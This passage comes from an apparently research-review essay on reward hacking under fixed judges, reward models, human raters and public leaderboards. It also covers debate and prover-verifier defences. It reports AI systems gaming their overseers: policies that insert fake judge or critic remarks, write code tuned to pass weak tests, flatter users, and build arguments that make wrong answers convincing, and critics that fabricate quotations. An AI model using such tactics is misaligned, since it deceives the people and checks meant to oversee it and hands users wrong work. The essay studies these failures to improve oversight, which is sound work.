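| Policy and judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Average step at which fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
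|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 6.3 times | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B judge | 4.9 times | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B judge | 3.1 times | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 2.0 times | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage failed sooner and more completely. This was also true when Wang measured advantage by skill, using the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy. Relative ability therefore cannot be the only factor. The judges that held up better were also better in absolute terms.

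Across all twelve pairs, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower fooled fractions, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The fooled fraction correlated more weakly with the capability gap, at −0.30, and that correlation could have been zero. Twelve pairs are too few to establish that one correlation is stronger than the other, and the intervals are too narrow because the pairs share policies and judges. The speed of hacking did not correlate clearly with either measure. When Wang used AUC to predict the fooled fractions of three further judges, the predicted order was correct, but a random guess would also be correct one time in six.

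Wang's results don't directly contradict those of Kenton and colleagues, because nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy. The one exception, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge paired with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Its fooled fraction was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for a judge as large as the policy. Both are close to the maximum of 1, so a difference would have been hard to detect. Kenton and colleagues also found that weakening their judge made hacking faster. This could be because the weaker judge was worse at judging or because it was further behind the policy.

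However, judge quality is hard to reduce to one number. Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but gold scores fell for policies trained on the larger judge and rose for those trained on the smaller one. Wang also cites work by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in which more accurate mathematics checkers were still vulnerable to reward hacking, especially after further training as checkers. Wang therefore limits the AUC result to general-purpose models not specially trained as judges.

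The same judge's false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, which is strong evidence for independence in that setting. But a judge can guide training well without independence. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against a frozen judge built on a 27-billion-parameter model. The judge saw each solution and estimated the probability that its answer was right, without first writing an answer of its own. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match the actual share of right answers in a sample from other models.

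After 100 steps, the policy's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking.

This is the best evidence that a frozen judge doesn't have to fail, although it comes from one short run per reward, and the researchers' company makes the judge. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the judge was both good in absolute terms and far larger than the policy, and the policy's high starting accuracy left relatively few wrong answers to exploit. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, when only 17% were. The resulting policy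 scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the answer key, though one run each is too few to be sure of that difference.

Zhou's formula helps show how the explanations fit together. The policy's accuracy determines how many wrong answers reach the judge. The judge's quality affects how many of them it accepts at first, and probably how far training can raise that number. If the judge first answers the problem independently, its own error rate limits the false positives however long training continues. Relative ability still matters here, because a judge that cannot solve the problems has a high error rate and gains little from answering first.

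The evidence comes mostly from small models. Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and Zhou's at most 14 billion, and both relied mainly on grade-school mathematics. Current frontier models are far more capable. During training they can, for example, work out what a particular judge is likely to accept, which these policies could not. A better test would train strong policies against judges of varying quality on problems that the policies can solve and the judges can't, with and without a requirement that the judge answer first. None of the twelve pairs clearly meets that condition, even though developers will face it if they keep a judge fixed while their models improve.

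## Human raters and public votes as the judge

Developers often train automated judges to reproduce human verdicts. Human raters come close to being fixed-strength overseers themselves. Unlike a frozen network, a rater who discovers a trick can watch for it next time. But raters have a few minutes for each answer, limited attention and whatever knowledge they brought to the job, and none of these grows because the model has improved. Developers can hire experts or allow more time, but they then pay more for every answer.

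A model can win people's approval in several ways without doing better work. Raters may be unable to tell that an answer is wrong. They may also understand an answer fully and like it for reasons other than quality. And a company can put many models to a public vote and release whichever gets the most votes.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder for people to catch. In their question-answering task, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argues for its choice. In their programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the problem's official tests (34 on average).

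No live raters took part in the training. For question answering, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. For programming, they observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest official tests.

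Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
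|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. The false-positive rates in the third column cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems it failed do not affect them. After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

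The raters tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). By contrast, training on true correctness raised accuracy and increased the false-positive rate much less.

The programming result looks most like learning an opponent's habits. The students relied on a few simple tests, and the model had learned to write programs that pass simple tests. One of its programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easier to find because the code was more clearly structured. The reward came from an automatic substitute for human judges, yet the programs also misled the students, much as Zhou's convincing wrong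 answers also misled other judges.

### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average length, so the question-answering model seldom saw enough of the story to answer. When they asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. A model that guessed on those and got all the others right would score only about 57%. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they could reward arguments only for how plausible they sounded.

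Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Arena-based reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model with the old restrictions on what it and the reward model could read. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the proxy score rises, and they did not see this happen. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Their definition does not cover the main finding of Wen and colleagues, who reported that wrong answers became more convincing while accuracy stayed flat. Checking for that requires people, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

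Wen's team told them that it had left the information out deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. But the original paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice. The human measurements still show that a policy trained against a judge that cannot check facts can mislead people who can check them but are short of time. These measurements are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least in question answering.

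There is less reason to doubt the programming result, but the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has rerun the experiment without those limits.

The rerun also shows why it matters whether a policy can earn reward by giving more correct answers. Suppose people still accepted 70% of wrong answers after the repairs. At 72% accuracy, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved, compared with 35% at 50% accuracy. Zhou's handicapped mathematics model, like Wen's original model, had little chance of earning more reward through accuracy. The risk of people approving wrong answers is greatest on tasks where the policy can't become much more accurate but can still become more persuasive.

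### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot users can reward the wrong thing even when they aren't mistaken about an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

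OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

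The checks before release gave conflicting results. The new model generally did well in offline tests, although none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response.

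The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

The trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on much the same judgment. Thumbs-up ratings helped train the model and were among the measures used to test it. Orsula's air hockey agent likewise looked excellent against the program it had trained on. The expert testers judged by different standards and noticed something that did not show up in the users' ratings.

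The resemblance to overfitting is limited. KataGo's evaluation of its rings was wrong, and playing out the game showed this. A rater who enjoys flattery isn't making that kind of error, and might give the same rating after considering the answer for an hour. The poker solver that overfitted to a simplified game is a closer parallel, because its target also differed from the one that mattered. More skilled raters don't correct such a difference if they have the same tastes. OpenAI also changed several things at once and published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain.

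### Llama 4 and the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, turns people's preferences into a public ranking. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

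When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" that was not the model it released to the public. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the announcement on his blog. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the rating put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

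LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human preferences. It also published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. The Decoder also reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times when he left the company that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

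Voters may have liked the longer, livelier answers, found them harder to fault, or both. The votes alone aren't enough to determine which. Either way, two versions of the same model ranked far apart, and Meta had adapted one of them to this audience.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Meta had also tested many other variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about two million contests and identified 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard in the three months leading up to Llama 4. Companies could see how each variant did and publish only the score of the one they released.

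The highest of several scores tends to be too high, even if all the variants are equally good, because each rating is the true value plus some luck in the votes. If the standard error is s points, the best of two identical entries is rated 0.56s too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2s too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of error imply that s was about 11, so picking the best of 27 such copies would add a little over 20 points.

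LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, and a 17-point gap is ordinary luck. But someone who publishes only the better score would benefit from that luck.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of contests instead of half, and said this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

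New votes remove the effect of luck, but they come from a public with the same tastes. If a company tests 27 variants that really differ and keeps the one with the most appealing style, that variant will keep winning. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called optimizing for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". Whether it is depends on how closely those preferences match quality, and the experimental Llama 4 suggests that they can match it poorly.

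Training on Arena data is a stronger way to adapt to the voters. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the site, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't measure votes on the site. The MMLU scores don't settle whether the model overfit either, because a model can get better at answering people's requests without knowing more facts. Both sides had a stake in the argument. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

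Picking the top scorer from a list of finished models is less like overfitting to an opponent than the other ways to win approval without better work. If the models are identical, the top score is inflated because it is the best of several noisy measurements, not because the selection exploits a weakness in the voters. If the models differ, selection favours whatever the voters like, but only weakly. Choosing one of 27 models uses less than five bits of information about the voters, whereas reinforcement learning can draw on scores for many thousands of answers.

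The platform has since changed some of its rules. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test multiple variants privately. Arena labels scores from these tests preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and it removes a model tested before release if the public version differs. Arena's *FAQ* adds that the rating formula can adjust for style, which helps with known biases such as a preference for heavy formatting.

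In October 2026, Arena also introduced an alignment ranking, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It measures whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. A visitor comparing two polished answers could easily miss any of these faults.

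## Critics trained alongside the policy, and reward models that are updated

A frozen judge or reward model falls behind because only the policy improves. Developers can give the overseer a helper that improves along with the policy, or retrain the overseer itself. How much either change helps depends largely on where the new information about right and wrong answers comes from.

### A critic that shares the policy's network

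In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue before a judge and each is rewarded for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported more accurate verdicts from judges after such training. Its debaters argued over reading questions with two possible answers, and the researchers assigned the sides, so debaters had to defend wrong answers half the time. Kenton and colleagues let the policy find its own answer and asked whether debate training improves that answer.

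They kept their frozen mathematics judge, which votes eight times on each final answer, and added a critic. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique, and the judge reads all three before voting. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class network serves as both solver and critic, under different prompts, so the critic's mathematical ability can grow with the solver's. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

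The solver's reward is still the share r of favourable votes, and the critic's is 1 − r. With six favourable votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and subtracting a half from each would make it zero-sum without changing either player's incentives. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say they would discard the critic after training and deploy only the solver's first answer.

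They measured the judge's accuracy by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. It is correct 85 times, and its MCC is 0.58. If the policy then learns to write more convincingly, the judge might accept all 75 right answers and 22 wrong ones. It would be correct 78 times, but its MCC would fall to 0.30. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

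| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | Reward keeps rising; accuracy and MCC fall |
| Solver and critic, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak; MCC holds for much longer |
| Solver alone, rewarded by the answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Training on the answer key shows roughly how much improvement was available. Debate recovered

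(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45,

or 45% of the gap between the two single-player conditions. The percentage is less certain than it looks, because it rests on one run with the answer key. If that run's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.9%, the share would be about two thirds. The comparison between debate and the solver alone is firmer, with four runs against three, but the difference is only two percentage points.

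How a method behaves after its accuracy peaks matters more in practice, because if the accuracy holds, developers don't have to find the peak without correct answers to check against.

### How the unopposed solver fooled the judge

The solver that trained alone learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

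One late example concerned a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 was always typed first after lunch, so only the first seven letters could vary. Each was either typed already or not, which gave 2^7 = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might receive it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, and the total over all cases is 704. The solver surrounded its answer with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in the prompts), and the judge accepted it.

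Such tricks carry over easily from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth of the data for training, the policy trained on the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was smaller for the policy trained on the judge's votes. They suggest this is because the judge makes the same mistakes on all kinds of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A policy can therefore overfit to a judge without overfitting to the training problems, and testing it on new problems with the same judge won't reveal the overfitting to the judge.

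With a critic present, the solver no longer showed these behaviours late in training, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. To check that the two roles were still learning, the researchers matched each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other, since a steady win rate between current versions would have been little evidence of this, as in SPIRAL. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycling.

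Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver may have moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the damage depended on that distance. Slower training less easily explains the higher peak. Training the solver alone at the lower learning rate, for more steps, would help separate the effect of slower training from that of debate.

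### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic is rewarded by the same fallible judge, so it too can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that, in early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, won on almost all problems and caused the solver's accuracy to collapse. Accuracy no longer collapsed after they limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess.

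The limited critics were still far from ideal. Some critiques identified real gaps in the solution, while others picked at ambiguities in the problem or demanded a verdict in capital letters. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did so, because confirming a solution earned it no reward. Reward also overrode a prompt that told the solver to give wrong answers, and training brought the solver's peak accuracy back to about the usual level.

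Kenton and colleagues consider judge-hacking by the critic the default outcome of debate training with current models. They point to concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. The critic learned to win with spurious objections, yet the solver's accuracy increased. The policy was a Qwen3 model that had nearly mastered the problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by keeping its reasoning short.

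A solver can improve under a judge that rejects most right answers, as long as right answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. Suppose an aggressive critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. A right answer then earns 0.20 on average and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favours right answers. The judge in the introductory example accepted every right answer, yet it pushed training the wrong way because confident bluffs earned more than honest attempts. The critic's bluffs become harmful when they succeed equally often against right and wrong answers, because the reward then no longer distinguishes between them.

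The judge also limits what an honest critic can contribute. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic with correct labels. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change for the critic to learn easily how to explain wrong answers.

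### Whether the critic has to keep training

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic along with the solver is essential. In their preliminary experiments, frozen critics gave about the same results as no critic, or worse. This fits the evidence from games, because a frozen critic and a frozen judge together are still a fixed target. The solver can learn which errors that critic misses, much as AlphaStar's exploiters learned to beat particular agents.

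Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, found no such advantage for an adapting critic. It simulated training by selecting from samples. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal-proof problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged the pairs. The researchers then calculated the outcome if the solver always submitted the best of n solutions and the critic answered with the most damaging of m critiques.

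On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging critique made no significant difference in any of the three domains.

Both findings may be right, because the simulated pressure was light. By Gao and colleagues' formula, choosing the best of 20 responses moves a policy only about 2 nats from its starting point, and the solver learns nothing from one problem that it could use on the next. With reinforcement learning, a solver can find a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Arcadia Alignment calls its results inconclusive on whether optimizing the critic helps, and suggests that the benefit might appear only once the solver starts to exploit the unoptimized critic.

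### Weaker judges and second replies

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy on held-out problems almost matched the result with the standard judge and a critic. The reply didn't help with the standard judge, whose accuracy was already holding up.

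The transcripts are less encouraging because they show that, when the judge was weak, the critic often invented quotations from the solution and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters. The solver's reply may have helped mainly by exposing the critic's fabrications.

That would explain why Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found no benefit from further replies. They did not train their debaters, and their critic was free to agree with the solution, so there was less bluffing to expose. They paired strong models with weaker judges from the same families and measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights a judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. Their follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics.

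| Task | Debater and judge | Judge sees answer only | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
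| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

One critique clearly improved the judge's score in four of the eight cases and changed it little in the others. In the programming and puzzle experiments, the judge improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good classifiers, and the judge mostly summarized the critique instead of testing it. Because both conditions were missing in the same two of only five pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more.

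Even the judges that benefited may have been deferring to a better-informed critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic probably errs on harder problems, which would explain some of the gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict without checking it. This does little harm while the critic has no incentive to mislead. But Kenton and colleagues' method rewards the critic for every rejection, which would make a deferential judge easy to exploit.

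### Retraining the verifier

Debate leaves the judge frozen and relies on the critic to make up for its weaknesses. In a prover-verifier game, the judge itself learns. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, alternated between training a small verifier and a larger prover, both from the GPT-4 family, on grade-school mathematics:

1. Train a verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds. An answer key supplies the labels.
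2. Train a prover to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convince it.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round from the original weights.

The sneaky prover serves the same purpose as AlphaStar's exploiters, and the growing collection of solutions keeps the verifier from forgetting tricks it has already seen. Each round stops once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The verifier eventually loses every round, as in the attack-and-defence rounds in Go, so the useful measure is how long the sneaky prover takes to reach that point.

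The verifiers' robustness lasted longer with each round. Kirchner and colleagues tested them against freshly trained attackers that either had only the sneaky role or were rewarded simply for being convincing. After the first round, none of these attackers managed within 8,000 steps to fool a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier trained with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fifth and last round. The researchers caution that their attacks were far from exhaustive. Tseng and colleagues' Go program also looked robust against a moderately trained attacker, but a longer attack beat it.

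A larger verifier was not always better. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of such a similar model. The sneaky solutions also had to resemble the helpful ones. With a different reward, the two apparently developed distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics. The sneaky prover then did not consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds.

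Compared with training only for correctness, the method produces solutions that are easier for people to check but less often right. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became hard to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions ended up as easy to judge as the original model's and were right much more often than the original model's.

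The sneaky prover's solutions, meanwhile, became harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study, which were written to pass simple tests, also misled people. Training against a weak checker seems to help or harm human reviewers depending on whether the reward also requires a correct answer.

### Fresh comparisons for a reward model

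Reward models can be retrained in a similar way. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold reward model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these choices. They then trained the policy, which had 410 million parameters, against the new proxy. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most proxies had 70 million, so the model providing the training labels was usually about a hundred times larger than the overseer trained on them.

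In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below its starting level once it had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth regardless of what the researchers tried.

Later rounds bring both newer comparisons and more of them, and Wolf and colleagues' variants help separate the two effects. Proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts had no more data than the first proxy but still prevented the collapse, which shows that comparisons of the current policy's own outputs help even when the amount of data doesn't grow. Keeping all the earlier comparisons as well gave the best results. Averaging the scores of all the proxies so far was not significantly better than using the newest one alone.

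A better reward model couldn't always fix an overoptimized policy. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most reliable procedure. Policies that continued from the previous round stayed overoptimized, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Developers who retrain the overseer after noticing a problem may therefore have to discard some of the policy's training too.

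### Updating without new labels

Huang and colleagues update their reward model after every training step without collecting new labels, which are expensive. Their reward model also reads the policy's hidden states, the internal activations produced as the policy processes a response. After each step, the method trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring response to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. A further term in the training objective widens the differences between scores. These updates change only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states.

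With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, the win rate on a standard chat benchmark rose from 30.2% with a frozen reward model to 38.2%. The answers became slightly shorter, so the gain did not come from padding. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the win rate to 26.4%. On a test set of ordinary response pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information that the original reward model lacked.

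However, the method cannot detect when its top-scoring response is bad. If a confident bluff gets the highest score, the update raises that score further relative to the lowest-scoring response. Higher accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't rule this out, since such agreement was a poor predictor of hacking for Liu and colleagues' judges. Rewards during training were also higher than with the frozen model, which could mean better answers or more successful exploits. The results therefore don't show how much hacking remains.

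An overseer needs outside information to correct an error that the policy has learned to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues got it from an answer key, and Wolf and colleagues from a much larger reward model. Both sources were correct by construction in those experiments. Developers who have neither usually rely on human raters, but new labels help only if the raters notice the new tricks. Wen and colleagues' readers often missed them, and a reward model retrained on their judgments would learn to approve the same wrong answers.

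Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working for longer than retraining as models improve, because debate draws its information from the policy's own ability. It needs no answer key, but the judge must be able to follow true objections without being persuaded by false ones. Developers could also combine the approaches by using debates to produce better labels for the overseer. Kenton and colleagues cite one attempt, by Lang and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data from stronger debaters.

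## What carries over from games to overseers, and what does not

In air hockey, the learner overfitted to one program and lost to another, while in Go the weakness was in the frozen opponent, KataGo, and the adversary won by exploiting it. A frozen judge is in KataGo's position, so the main concern in oversight is how exploitable the judge is, whereas most research on games studies how exploitable the learner is.

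| | Games | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What trains | The learner | The policy |
| What stays fixed | The opponent | The reward model or judge |
| What training maximizes | The score against that opponent | The proxy score |
| What developers want | Strong play against anyone | A high true score |
| What training can exploit | The opponent's habits | The overseer's errors |
| Where the failure appears | In games against other opponents | In the work itself |
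| How researchers detect it | Unfamiliar opponents, or a new attacker trained against the learner | An answer key, a gold model or careful human checking |

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agent that overfits to one opponent fails to generalize, whereas a policy that exploits its judge is already failing at the task it trained on. The rules of a game decide who has won, so the air hockey agent that trained only against the baseline really did beat it, and its narrow training did no harm until it faced a different opponent. A judge's approval doesn't make an answer right. Zhou's judge passed 94% of answers when only 20% were right, so most of the answers it passed were wrong, and the policy had failed before it faced any other judge.

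A perfect opponent and a perfect overseer also affect the learner differently. Every policy scores the same on average against a perfect rock-paper-scissors player, so the learner has no reason to prefer robust play. A perfect judge gives each output its true score, so a policy trained against it learns to do good work, as far as it can. An answer key is a perfect judge of final answers, and it never changes. Keeping an overseer fixed is therefore harmless if the overseer makes no errors. But an answer key checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer still passes. Kenton and colleagues likewise told their judge to rule on the answer and not the reasoning.

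An opposing player wins when the learner loses, and even a frozen one makes moves intended to beat the learner, whereas a judge gains nothing from the policy's failure. Much of what the judge approves of is good, so the policy can earn more reward either by working better or by exploiting the judge's errors, and training favours whichever is easier to find. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the true score rose before it fell, but in Zhou's main experiment, where accuracy was hard to improve, it hardly rose. Debate adds an opponent, the critic.

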